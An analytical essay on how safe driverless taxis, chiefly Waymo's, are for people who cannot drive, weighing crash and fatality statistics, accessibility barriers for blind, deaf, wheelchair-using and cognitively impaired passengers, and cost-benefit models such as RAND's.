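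Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. Waymo cites a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. A second study, covering about 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo's cars were compared only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Waymo staff took part in both studies.

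These were claims that other people made against the driver or operator. If a drunk driver hits a Waymo and injures its passenger, the passenger would normally claim on the drunk driver's insurance, so the injury would not appear in Waymo's claims. Claims are therefore better evidence of how often the cars cause harm than of how often their passengers are harmed.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it can include companies that publish no mileage. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the categories the government uses for human drivers' crashes. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller, between a fifth and just over half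 of the human share, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. In rear-end crashes, the automated car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind, whereas human drivers are in either position equally often.

Leaving out the dominant operator hardly changed that last ratio, which is mildly encouraging about the other companies, though few crashes remained. The turning result is less certain because the federal records provide no direct way to check how well the model identified turning crashes. A reassuring mix of crashes also doesn't rule out a company having far too many of them.

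### Choices that change the results

Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for unreported crashes, using an NHTSA estimate that 32% of their injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82%. The adjustment is reasonable, but the 32% is a national estimate and the true figure may vary from city to city.

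In San Francisco, IIHS put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo put it at 6.71. Under-reporting explains only a small part of that gap, and most of the rest probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not drive. Waymo gave most weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes. Adjusting IIHS's rate only for under-reporting puts Waymo's recent injury rate in San Francisco about 64% below the human rate, instead of the 90% that the company reports. Waymo's method better matches the streets its cars use, but the gap between the two baselines is a good reason to distrust precise percentages.

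Both comparisons leave out freeways, but the remaining roads still differ between Waymo and human drivers. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. At least a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. Faster crashes cause worse injuries, so this difference probably makes Waymo's injury figures look better. Waymo now drives on some freeways, but not yet enough to publish a comparison.

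In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, the Waymo car was empty, so it had no occupants to injure. Jang found that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes injured somebody, but the figure rose to 44% when a passenger was aboard. The figure for human drivers was 66%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes. They cannot explain Waymo's 82% reduction in airbag crashes, because airbags go off whether or not anybody is aboard.

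Nobody publishes the injury rate over miles with passengers, which a passenger would want to know, but it can be estimated roughly. If half of the 50 million miles in the IIHS study carried passengers, which is close to the share in California in 2026, the 33 crashes with passengers happened over about 25 million miles. At most 15 of those crashes injured anyone, so the rate is at most 0.6 per million miles, still about 60% below the human rate.

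The risk to other road users depends on the total distance driven for each ride. Someone who drives 4.25 miles, the average length of a Waymo ride in California, adds 4.25 miles of traffic. If 48% of its miles are empty, a Waymo drives about 8.2 miles to provide the same ride. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes then falls to about 66% when measured per ride instead of per mile. The adjustment would be smaller if the alternative were a taxi or a lift from a relative, because they also drive some miles without the passenger. It also affects Waymo's claim, in a September 2026 statement, that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Waymo reached that number by assuming that human drivers would have driven all of its miles, including the empty ones.

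The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that crashing less often than people do does not by itself make a vehicle "safe". Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, IIHS's 81% reduction would be 62% when measured against them.

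### Deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has not driven enough miles for one to be statistically meaningful. We can estimate the number of miles needed by assuming that fatal crashes happen independently, at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, it must drive *n* miles without a fatal crash, where *n* is large enough that a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so *n* is about 3/*r*.

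About 100 people a day die on American roads, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. That is 1.14 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 263 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. In the IIHS data, which are closer to Waymo's conditions, human drivers in the four urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Against that rate, the fleet would need 136 million miles. The IIHS rate is higher partly because it counts each vehicle involved, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. A fleet's crashes should be counted the same way.

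Waymo's 271 million miles exceed both requirements, but they were not free of fatal crashes. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, lists three up to August 2026:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding vehicle ploughed into a line of cars at a traffic light. An empty Waymo was one of the six vehicles it hit, and a passenger in another car died (Highways News' *San Francisco* called the Waymo "entirely blameless").
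- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and, according to the company, yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another vehicle hit him and drove off, as Boing Boing (2025) reported.
- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into an empty Waymo in the opposite lane. Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*, reported the death the next morning.

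Other drivers seem to have started or caused most of the harm in these crashes, although nobody has explained why the motorcyclist hit the Waymo. It would still be wrong to drop these crashes from Waymo's side of the comparison, because the human figures also include crashes in which someone hit a driver waiting at a red light.

Only the San Francisco and Tempe crashes fall within Waymo's figures to June 2026. With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the required distance rises from 136 million miles to about 286 million. Waymo's 271 million miles are just short of that. At the human rate, a fleet driving that far would be expected to have about six fatal-crash involvements and would have a 6% chance of two or fewer. This is decent evidence that Waymo's cars are less often involved in fatal crashes, but it falls slightly short of 95% confidence. The comparison also favors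 Waymo, because the human rate includes faster roads, where crashes are more often fatal.

If Dallas is also counted, the requirement rises to about 352 million miles, and the company has not published its mileage since June. The total could change again, because a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

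None of the three people killed was a Waymo passenger. That is reassuring, but if about 48% of all the miles were driven empty, as in California, only about 141 million miles were driven with anyone on board. Showing that passengers die at a lower rate than the national one would take 263 million miles without a passenger death. The national rate includes pedestrians, so a comparison with the lower rate for vehicle occupants alone would take even more.

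A small service for non-drivers could never establish its own death rate. Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day each would take about 186 years to cover 136 million miles, and even a fleet with a fifth of the human rate would have only a 55% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Injuries are a more practical measure. At the human rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, two million miles without one would be enough, and the same twenty cars could drive that in under three years.

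### A child in Santa Monica, and hazards without a crash

Injury counts do not show whether the car was driving sensibly before a crash. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, described the crash in a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just let a passenger out and was empty. It was going 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, when the girl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb, and a remote assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services.

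Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). TechSpot reported that, according to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. This presumably assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. NHTSA, which opened its own investigation, noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down before the girl appeared. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its account.

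Some dangerous driving never appears in crash figures. According to the NTSB, Austin's school district reported that several Waymos passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. One of the buses was on a route for pupils with special needs. A child who is deaf, or who cannot move out of the way quickly, depends more than others on traffic stopping. In Atlanta, passengers said they were stranded when their Waymo drove into floodwater (Turnbull, 2026, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*). An able-bodied passenger might wade out, but one who uses a wheelchair probably could not.

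### What carries over to people who cannot drive

Waymo's record does not show how safe other companies' vehicles are. In 2018 an Uber automated test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Tempe, according to NBC Bay Area. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes later closed. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, but without mileage figures they could not tell whether Cruise's cars crashed more often than Waymo's or than human drivers. Reyes counted at least 234 reported crashes involving companies other than Waymo from June 2025 to July 2026, but the distance their vehicles drove is also unknown.

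The record also doesn't cover every kind of place. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow, and all its published miles are urban. There is therefore the least evidence for rural non-drivers, who have the fewest buses.

An 80-year-old with brittle bones is more likely than a 30-year-old to be badly hurt in any given crash, whoever is driving. If automated cars reduced every kind of crash by the same proportion, her risk would fall by the same percentage as everyone else's. Her absolute risk would still be higher, and the cars would prevent more injuries among people like her.

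But the reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Those rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The overall figure may therefore overstate the benefit for a passenger with a fragile neck, or one in a wheelchair without a head restraint. In 5 of the 33 occupied Waymos in the IIHS study, at least one person was not wearing a seat belt, and people who need help fastening a belt may be more likely to travel without one. Crash figures also do not cover falls while boarding or during hard braking.

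The average driver is also the wrong comparison for many non-drivers. If they would otherwise have taken a taxi, the relevant crash rate is that of taxi drivers, who are probably soberer than average but may be more tired. Waymo says no public data exist to make that comparison properly. Paratransit drivers may be safer still, and their vehicles are often larger. A relative may be much worse than average, such as a husband of 85 who still drives because his wife no longer can. Some people with failing sight would otherwise drive themselves, so an automated car could take a very dangerous driver off the road.

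Walking to a bus stop carries different risks from riding in a car, including falls on broken pavements, which road crash statistics do not include. A blind man who takes a Waymo instead of walking along a busy road may be safer even if the car drives no better than an average driver, but nobody has measured whether he is.

A trip that would not otherwise have been made does not replace one with a human driver, so all of its crash risk is additional. Based on Waymo's figures, that risk is about one injury crash per 180,000 rides, including miles driven without passengers. Someone who took two rides a day would expect one such crash in about 250 years, and the person hurt might be outside the car.

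## The help a human driver gives besides driving

Crash rates measure only the driving. A taxi driver may also ring the doorbell, put out a ramp, fasten straps, notice that a passenger has gone quiet and point out the entrance. Some people could not travel without this help, however well the vehicle drove.

*The impact of automated transport on disabled people* (Knightley, Holcombe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 808 members of a British panel of disabled consumers. Of these, 40% needed another person's help to get in or out of a vehicle or during the journey. The share is probably higher among people who cannot drive, because 69% of respondents held a full or provisional licence.

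Warwick Science Park's *Self-driving cars will be part of the future* describes a University of Warwick study of what disabled people expect from driverless taxis. They complained mostly about drivers' attitudes in ordinary taxis, but their main worry about driverless ones was whether anybody would be there to help. Even so, positive feelings about having no driver were associated with an expectation of greater freedom to travel. The researchers claim to include the views of more than 39,000 people, but they held only 32 interviews, with staff of disability organisations who spoke for their members. The Australian Department of Infrastructure heard the same worry about losing the driver's help in two focus groups.

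### Booking and finding the car

Researchers know much more about blind passengers and wheelchair users than about deaf passengers and passengers with dementia. Of the 70 sources that Knightley and colleagues reviewed, 27 covered impaired sight and 15 covered wheelchair use, but only 6 covered cognitive impairment and 3 covered deafness. Predictions about how deaf passengers and passengers with dementia would manage in a driverless taxi therefore involve more guesswork.

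People who book a taxi by phone can explain what they need, and the driver can come to the door if they don't appear. A driverless service usually replaces both with an app. This suits deaf people, who no longer have to make a phone call. But a person with dementia may forget the booking or get into someone else's car. A relative could book remotely, but someone still has to bring the passenger out when the car arrives. People without smartphones need another way to book. In *Designing Autonomy for All*, Severs suggests street call points, similar to the button units at pedestrian crossings, that would accept a travel card or scan a prepaid paper ticket.

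The blind woman has to find an electric car that is silent when it stops. Waymo's *Mobility and Accessibility* lists a button in the app that sounds the car's horn. One man in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* thought this kind of signal was too short. He had only begun to locate the sound by the second honk, and then it stopped. Another participant complained that he could not feel where to push the flush door handles on a Tesla.

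That Australian study consisted of six focus groups with 16 blind and partially sighted people. Each group rode through a city and its suburbs for about 45 minutes in a van whose driver kept silent to imitate an automated vehicle. The participants then talked in a laboratory while handling objects representing different kinds of touch signal, such as a vibrating disc and a heat pad. They knew a person was driving, so the study is better evidence about the information they wanted than about how far they would trust a driverless car. They had also all managed to get to the study, and none had recently lost their sight. People who have just gone blind may need more help.

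Passengers can ask Waymo to pick them up on their own side of the street, but according to Waymo's *Accessibility features* they may still have to walk for a few minutes. A human driver who saw the blind woman waiting in the wrong place could walk over and fetch her. The wheelchair user may come to a kerb he cannot cross on the way to the car.

### Boarding and securing a wheelchair

*A Literature Review of Wheelchair Transportation Safety Relevant to Automated Vehicles* (Klinich, Manary and colleagues, 2022) advises wheelchair users to move to an ordinary vehicle seat if they can, because its belts and airbags protect them better. A taxi driver can then put the wheelchair in the boot, but in a driverless car the passenger would need a companion or a machine to do it.

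People who cannot move from a wheelchair to a car seat need a vehicle with a ramp or lift and a higher ceiling. Waymo's customers can order one, but Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles* says that a human drives it. These passengers therefore get help with the ramp and straps.

Even using a ramp can depend on communication between passenger and driver. Knightley and colleagues asked 11 disabled people to examine a parked automated minibus with a ramp that someone had to pull out by hand. The participants normally made eye contact with a bus driver to show that they needed the ramp, and they wondered what they would do with nobody on board. One wanted any automatic ramp to have a manual backup, reasoning that a manual ramp never breaks down. But that backup would be of little use to a wheelchair user travelling alone, with nobody there to pull it out.

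Once aboard, he needs a tiedown to hold the wheelchair to the floor and an occupant restraint, usually a lap and shoulder belt, to hold him. Together these are called a wheelchair tiedown and occupant restraint system. Voluntary American standards call for testing it in a simulated frontal crash at 48 km/h, with a deceleration of 20 g (twenty times the acceleration of gravity). At that deceleration, a 100 kg powered wheelchair pulls on its tiedown with a force of about 19,600 newtons (100 × 9.8 × 20), equal to the weight of two tonnes.

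The tiedown matters even if the vehicle never crashes. According to Klinich and colleagues, early automated vehicles could brake at up to 1 g in an emergency, whereas human drivers rarely exceed 0.4 g. An unsecured wheelchair that stays in place when a taxi driver brakes could slide or tip over when an automated vehicle brakes that hard. Even an automated vehicle that drives excellently would need the tiedown, because another driver could hit it at high speed.

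In 2022 no system on sale suited a wheelchair user travelling alone in a small shared vehicle:

| Way of securing the wheelchair | Can passengers use it alone? | Strong enough for a small vehicle? | Works with different wheelchairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom docking | Yes, but half the users in one study needed several attempts | Yes | No, it matches one wheelchair to one vehicle |
| Four straps | Few can | Yes | Yes, a wide range |
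| Rear-facing station | Yes | No | Yes |
| Universal docking (prototype) | Yes | Yes | Only those with standard fittings |

The four straps run from anchors in the floor to the wheelchair's frame, and few wheelchair users can reach and fasten all of them. A rear-facing station has no straps but works only on large buses, which are heavy enough that a crash usually slows them less violently than it would a car. In universal docking, two short vertical tubes on the lower back of the wheelchair fit into a standard clamp in the vehicle. In one trial, 20 people rode a bus for 15 minutes with each of three systems, and 14 preferred automatic docking to straps or a rear-facing station.

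As of 2022, no commercial product used universal docking. Wheelchair makers would have to add the tubes and vehicle makers the clamps, and neither has much reason to go first. A limited service might solve this more easily than a general one. A service with 200 registered wheelchair users, for example, could pay to fit tubes to their wheelchairs and buy vehicles with matching clamps. It would still have to check that each wheelchair frame was strong enough.

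Fitting the belt is a separate difficulty, because it has to lie across the pelvis and shoulder and armrests often get in the way. In the research that Klinich and colleagues reviewed, almost none of 29 people who drove or rode in private vehicles while seated in wheelchairs had a belt that fitted well. In an investigation of 69 crashes and other incidents, 81% of wheelchair occupants used their tiedowns properly, but only 29% wore a lap and shoulder belt properly. A prototype belt has its buckle on a rigid arm that swings into place when the passenger presses a hand control. It works best with armrests that are open at the front, so it would not suit every wheelchair.

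The other three passengers can use an ordinary seat belt, but they may not all keep it on. If the man with dementia unbuckles it, a driver can pull over and fasten it again. An automated car can detect the open buckle with a sensor and stop, but then somebody has to persuade him to refasten it. The deaf woman needs a written or flashing reminder instead of a spoken one.

### Changes of plan and emergencies

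A passenger who feels sick can ask a taxi driver to stop or turn back. One respondent to Knightley and colleagues' survey wanted to be able to ask for the nearest accessible toilet at any point in a journey. Passengers can talk to Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, while it drives, according to Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo's Newest Robotaxi* (2026). Speech is convenient for the blind woman, but the deaf woman may need to type.

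The man with dementia might ask to go to the house he moved out of thirty years ago. A driver could question this and ring his daughter, whereas an automated service might take him there. The operator could require his daughter to approve any change of destination. That would prevent some dangerous journeys, but it would also stop him from going home when he had a good reason to.

The participants in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* wanted to know why the vehicle had braked hard, as a driver or companion would tell them. Most preferred speech, but only on request. One man compared being told about a bicycle he could neither see nor avoid to being mocked. They found simple tactile cues useful, such as a raised mark on a button or a handle they could feel. Several saw no point in a seat that vibrated to signal nearby traffic, because they could do nothing about the traffic.

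In a medical emergency, a driver may notice that something is wrong before the passenger can ask for help. One person in Knightley and colleagues' focus groups carried an emergency button and a phone, but pointed out that neither would help if she were unconscious. Remote assistance staff could watch her through a camera or receive an alert from a heart-rate sensor. In the survey, 57% of respondents were comfortable with this kind of monitoring and 26% were not. Staff who spoke to the deaf woman through a loudspeaker and got no reply might wrongly conclude that she had passed out. Even after a correct alert, the passenger would get no help in person until an ambulance arrived.

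According to The Conversation, disabled people also fear being stranded by a breakdown or being unable to escape from a damaged car. A safe stop reduces the danger of a collision but doesn't get the passenger home. If the car fills with smoke, a wheelchair user has to release the chair, open the door and get down a ramp that may have lost power. The parked minibus had an emergency door near the back, but the space around it was too narrow for wheelchair users, so the main door would have been their only exit even if another vehicle had blocked it.

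A blind passenger needs to find the emergency door release by touch, and a deaf passenger needs a written explanation of why the vehicle has stopped. A passenger with dementia may try to get out into moving traffic. Locking the doors would protect that passenger from traffic but could kill them in a fire. The operator could make the doors easy to open only in an emergency, but then the vehicle would have to detect every emergency correctly.

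### Leaving the car and reaching the entrance

The last few metres can be the hardest part of the trip for a blind passenger. *Light My Way* (Meinhardt, von Abel and colleagues, 2025) began with a workshop for five blind and partially sighted people, who all relied on others, such as taxi drivers, when getting out of a vehicle. The participants wanted to know about approaching cyclists, obstacles, slippery ground, which side to get out on and the way to their destination. Most disliked having to scan the street with a smartphone, partly because they needed their hands to get out.

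The researchers then built PathFinder, a panel beside the car door. A needle points towards the destination, and five buttons each represent a direction outside the car. A button rises when there is an obstacle in its direction, and the passenger can press it to hear a description. The car also announces passing cyclists and pedestrians.

Sixteen people, including the five from the workshop, compared PathFinder with a system that used speech alone. They sat beside a real car door, facing screens that showed a city street and a country road. On average, they rated PathFinder's mental demand about 30% lower than that of speech alone (7.75 compared with 11.09). The researchers found no significant difference in usability or in how well people felt they understood their surroundings. Average safety ratings were almost the same for the city street and the country road with PathFinder, but lower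 for the city street with speech alone.

These results are promising, but they do not show that PathFinder prevents accidents, because nobody got out of the car. Some participants complained that neither system told them when a cyclist had passed and it was safe to leave. Participants took nearly two minutes on average with either system to decide that they knew enough. An automated taxi would therefore have to wait somewhere safe, perhaps with impatient drivers behind it.

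A sliding door removes one of these hazards, since it cannot swing into a cyclist or a post. The Ojai has sliding doors, Braille and more legroom, according to *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026). *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reported that it opened to all Waymo riders in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix in August. But an automatic door can create a different hazard. One Australian participant expected that he would walk into the door, thinking it was closed, or that it would open into him.

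At a hospital, a wheelchair user needs a dropped kerb and enough clear pavement for the ramp. A deaf passenger may not hear an approaching bicycle, so she needs a visible warning, but otherwise she can probably manage. A good driver would take a man with dementia to the reception desk, whereas a driverless car could bring him to the right hospital and leave him lost in the car park. Many taxi drivers would leave him there too, so the car should be compared with the help he gets now.

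### What passengers gain without a driver

Some drivers make travel harder by refusing to take guide dogs. Claire Stanley, a blind woman who uses a guide dog, told The Star that she had to "battle" to get Uber and Lyft drivers to pick her up in Washington, DC. In cities with driverless taxis, she and her dog could just get in. Waymo quotes a British advocate who says he hears about refusals of guide dogs every day. Waymo has an interest in publicising such complaints, but Stanley's experience suggests the problem is real.

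Many people in the Warwick study said that drivers also cancel trips when they see a wheelchair. The researchers suggest that drivers worry about losing earnings while they help a passenger board. Automation removes the driver's decision, but an operator can still exclude wheelchair users by choosing vehicles they cannot enter. In Nevada, a disability activist says that Waymo's service breaks accessibility law, and the company says it plans to comply (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims*).

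Riding alone also removes the risk of harassment by a driver and the need to make conversation. One woman in the British survey said that a car with nobody to talk to would be heaven for her autistic husband. Others would miss the company, and the Warwick researchers heard that chatting with the driver relieves some people's loneliness. A driverless car is also not completely private if staff can watch through a camera.

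The benefit may disappear when strangers share the vehicle. Disabled people who tried an automated bus in Edinburgh described intimidation and hate crimes by other passengers on public transport, and they wanted staff aboard to protect them. In the survey, 37% of respondents were very willing to ride in a privately owned automated vehicle, but only 20% in a shared one. People should have much less of this fear in a taxi that carries one passenger at a time, though no staff would be there to protect them if somebody forced their way in.

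### Attendants, remote staff and better vehicles

An attendant can provide nearly all the help a driver gives. The Edinburgh bus carried a safety driver and a "captain", who put out the ramp, took fares at people's seats and answered questions. The ten disabled people who tried the bus found the captain more helpful than an ordinary bus driver, who has to concentrate on the road. When the captain suggested that panic buttons could one day replace onboard staff, one woman asked how long help would take to arrive.

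Attendants would make rides more expensive. If an attendant costs $30 an hour and each passenger takes up 40 minutes of her time, including travel to the next pickup, she adds $20 to the cost of the ride, more than twice what Boston's transit agency paid for a whole ride-hailing trip. Six passengers sharing a minibus would bring this down to about $3.30 each. Operators could recruit from a larger group of people because an attendant does not need a driving licence, but they might not save much on wages.

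A hospital could instead employ attendants at its entrance. At the same wage, five minutes with a passenger would cost $2.50 if passengers arrived often enough to keep the attendants busy. An attendant could unfasten a wheelchair or take the man with dementia to reception. Someone would still have to help him leave home, and the attendant could not help if the car broke down on the way.

Five minutes with a remote helper would also cost $2.50. The helper could direct the blind woman to her car, explain an unexpected stop or call an ambulance. One Australian participant suggested connecting the car's cameras to Aira, a service in which people describe a blind customer's surroundings over the phone. The deaf woman would need text or a video call in sign language. But a remote helper cannot fasten a belt or push a wheelchair. Many passengers may also need help at once. If a network fault stopped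 40 cars and four helpers each spent five minutes per call, the last passengers would wait 45 minutes.

The cost of better vehicle design comes mainly at the start, and the benefit recurs on every ride. Raised markings and clear screens should be cheap, while ramps, docking and extra space cost more and may leave fewer seats. In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*, Giles (2026) reports that campaigners in London see driverless taxis as a diversion from making public transport accessible.

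For now, an experienced blind traveller or a deaf adult could probably use a well-designed driverless taxi with remote help. The man in the powered wheelchair needs an attendant until he can secure both his chair and himself, and even then he needs a reliable way out in an emergency. The man with dementia needs somebody beside him, though not necessarily a paid attendant. If his wife can no longer drive but is well enough to look after him on the journey, the taxi could take them both.

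## Weighing benefit against risk in one calculation

Deciding whether a ride is worth its risk means comparing things as different as a visit to a sister, a broken leg and an attendant's wages. The best-known calculation of when to allow automated vehicles on the road avoids such comparisons by counting only deaths.

### RAND's case for starting early

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) describes a model that Kalra and Groves built at RAND, an American research organisation, to estimate road deaths each year with and without automated vehicles. Users enter their own assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly automated vehicles will spread, how safe they will be at first and how fast their safety will improve.

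*The Enemy of Good* uses the model to compare three policies, which would allow automated vehicles once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. It tests each policy in 500 possible futures. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them, according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). In the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

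RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of American driving by 2060, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and do 80% of the driving by 2070, saving 580,000 lives.

From 2040 the cars are about equally safe in both futures, so after that the early start saves more lives only because more people are already using them. The initial 10% safety advantage contributes very little, since cars that were 10% safer and did 1% of American driving would prevent about 36 deaths a year.

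The result also depends on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting might do about as well if the cars could become much safer without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. Waymo has since come close to doing it, achieving its 81% reduction in injury crashes within about 50 million driverless miles, less than 0.002% of the distance Americans drive in a year. However, Waymo's result comes from parts of only four cities, while the model covered driving in general.

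A limited service would add little to this learning. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 730,000 miles in a year, which Waymo drives in California in about two days. A new operator might still learn something from those miles about its own cars, or about carrying wheelchair users.

Kalra did not recommend the most permissive policy. She warned that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry, and thought the best threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and said this had not influenced the work.

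For people who cannot drive, the model's main limit is that it was designed for automated miles that replace human driving. Users can add extra travel, but the model counts deaths, so extra travel can only make the result worse. Streetsblog's *Study: AVs Will Super-Charge VMT* (2026) describes an analysis of 26 earlier studies, which together predicted about 6% more vehicle miles. If all driving were automated and 10% safer per mile, 6% more driving would shrink the fall in deaths from 10% to about 5%. The National Academies cite an estimate that household travel would rise by 2% to 47%. At the top of that range, cars would have to be 32% safer per mile just to keep deaths level.

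Some of that extra travel would be a blind man's first trip alone in years. To count that benefit, a calculation needs a term for what he gains.

### The net benefit of one trip

In dollars, the net benefit of a single automated trip is

N = G − M·a + R·h − K

where

- N is the net benefit to everyone affected;
- G is the rider's gain after paying the fare, compared with what she would otherwise have done;
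- M is the number of miles the automated vehicle drives to provide the trip, including miles with nobody aboard;
- a is the average crash cost of each automated mile, counting harm to everyone;
- R is the number of miles driven for any human-driven ride that the trip replaces, including that ride's own empty miles;
- h is the average crash cost of each human-driven mile;
- K is the extra cost of the service that fares do not cover, less any subsidy saved on the ride it replaces.

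The RAND comparison is roughly the special case in which people switch from human to automated driving and nothing else changes. In that case G and K are zero, and R equals M, so N is M × (h − a), which is positive whenever the automated vehicle is safer than the human driver. For a new trip, R is zero, so G has to outweigh the whole crash risk.

Estimating *a* before a service starts requires a model of the situations the vehicle will encounter. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes multiplying each situation's frequency by the chance of a crash and the crash's severity, then adding up the results. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 10,000 miles and the car hits one in 1,000 of them. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* puts the cost of a visible but not disabling injury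 at $253,000. If every such crash caused one, this situation would add 2.5 cents a mile. The estimate omits any situation that nobody thought to list, and those may be the dangerous ones.

G is harder to estimate. USDOT (2024), the US transport department, has a standard rule for estimating the gain to people who start travelling because a trip has become cheaper or quicker. Suppose that, counting the fare and the value of her waiting time, a ride costs a woman $40 by taxi and $10 by automated vehicle. If she was already taking the taxi, she gains $30. If she starts travelling only because of the lower cost, her gain is between $0 and $30, and the department assumes half, or $15.

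This rule cannot value a trip if no suitable ride was previously available at any price, because there is no earlier cost to compare. Like any measure based on willingness to pay, it also undervalues poor riders' trips. The crash cost, however, uses a national average value for pain and death, so without a correction the calculation is biased against poor riders.

### A five-mile trip worth $15

Suppose a new 5-mile trip is worth $15 to the rider, and assume for now that her fare covers the cost of running the car. If the car drives 10 miles to provide the trip, N = 15 − 10a, so the trip breaks even at a crash cost of $1.50 a mile.

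Human driving costs much less than that. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates the harm from American crashes in 2019 at $1.37 trillion. About a quarter was economic loss, such as medical bills, lost work, damaged cars and traffic delays, and the rest was the value of lost quality of life. NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Crashes* counted 36,096 deaths that year at a rate of 1.11 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.25 trillion miles of driving. Crashes therefore cost an average of about $0.42 a mile.

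On these figures, the woman's trip would be worthwhile even in a vehicle 3.5 times as dangerous as the average human driver. Adding up welfare can therefore justify allowing a vehicle that no road safety official would want on the road.

The comparison does not depend much on the year. Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* gives a death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles for that year, so the risk of driving had changed little. Prices have risen, however. The National Safety Council valued a death in 2024 at $14.4 million, compared with Blincoe and colleagues' estimate of $11.3 million. Raising all crash costs in the same proportion gives about $0.54 a mile, and the break-even vehicle would still be nearly three times as dangerous as the average driver.

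The result depends more on which costs are counted. The National Safety Council also estimates the purely financial cost of crashes, at $559.3 billion over 3,294 billion miles in 2024, or $0.17 a mile. If only financial costs were counted, a vehicle almost nine times as dangerous as a human driver would break even. The calculation should therefore include pain and lost years of life, although their dollar values are much less certain than a repair bill.

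A vehicle as safe as Waymo's would pass easily. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% below the average for human drivers. If its crash cost were lower by the same percentage, it would be about $0.08 a mile, and the trip would carry $0.80 of expected harm and provide $15 of benefit.

### Empty miles and other changes to the example

The 10 vehicle miles are close to Waymo's recent average. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of its Californian miles were empty, so a 5-mile trip took 9.6 miles of driving. Hubbard reported that the share was 41.1% in the previous quarter. At that share, the same trip takes 8.5 miles and the break-even cost rises to $1.77 a mile.

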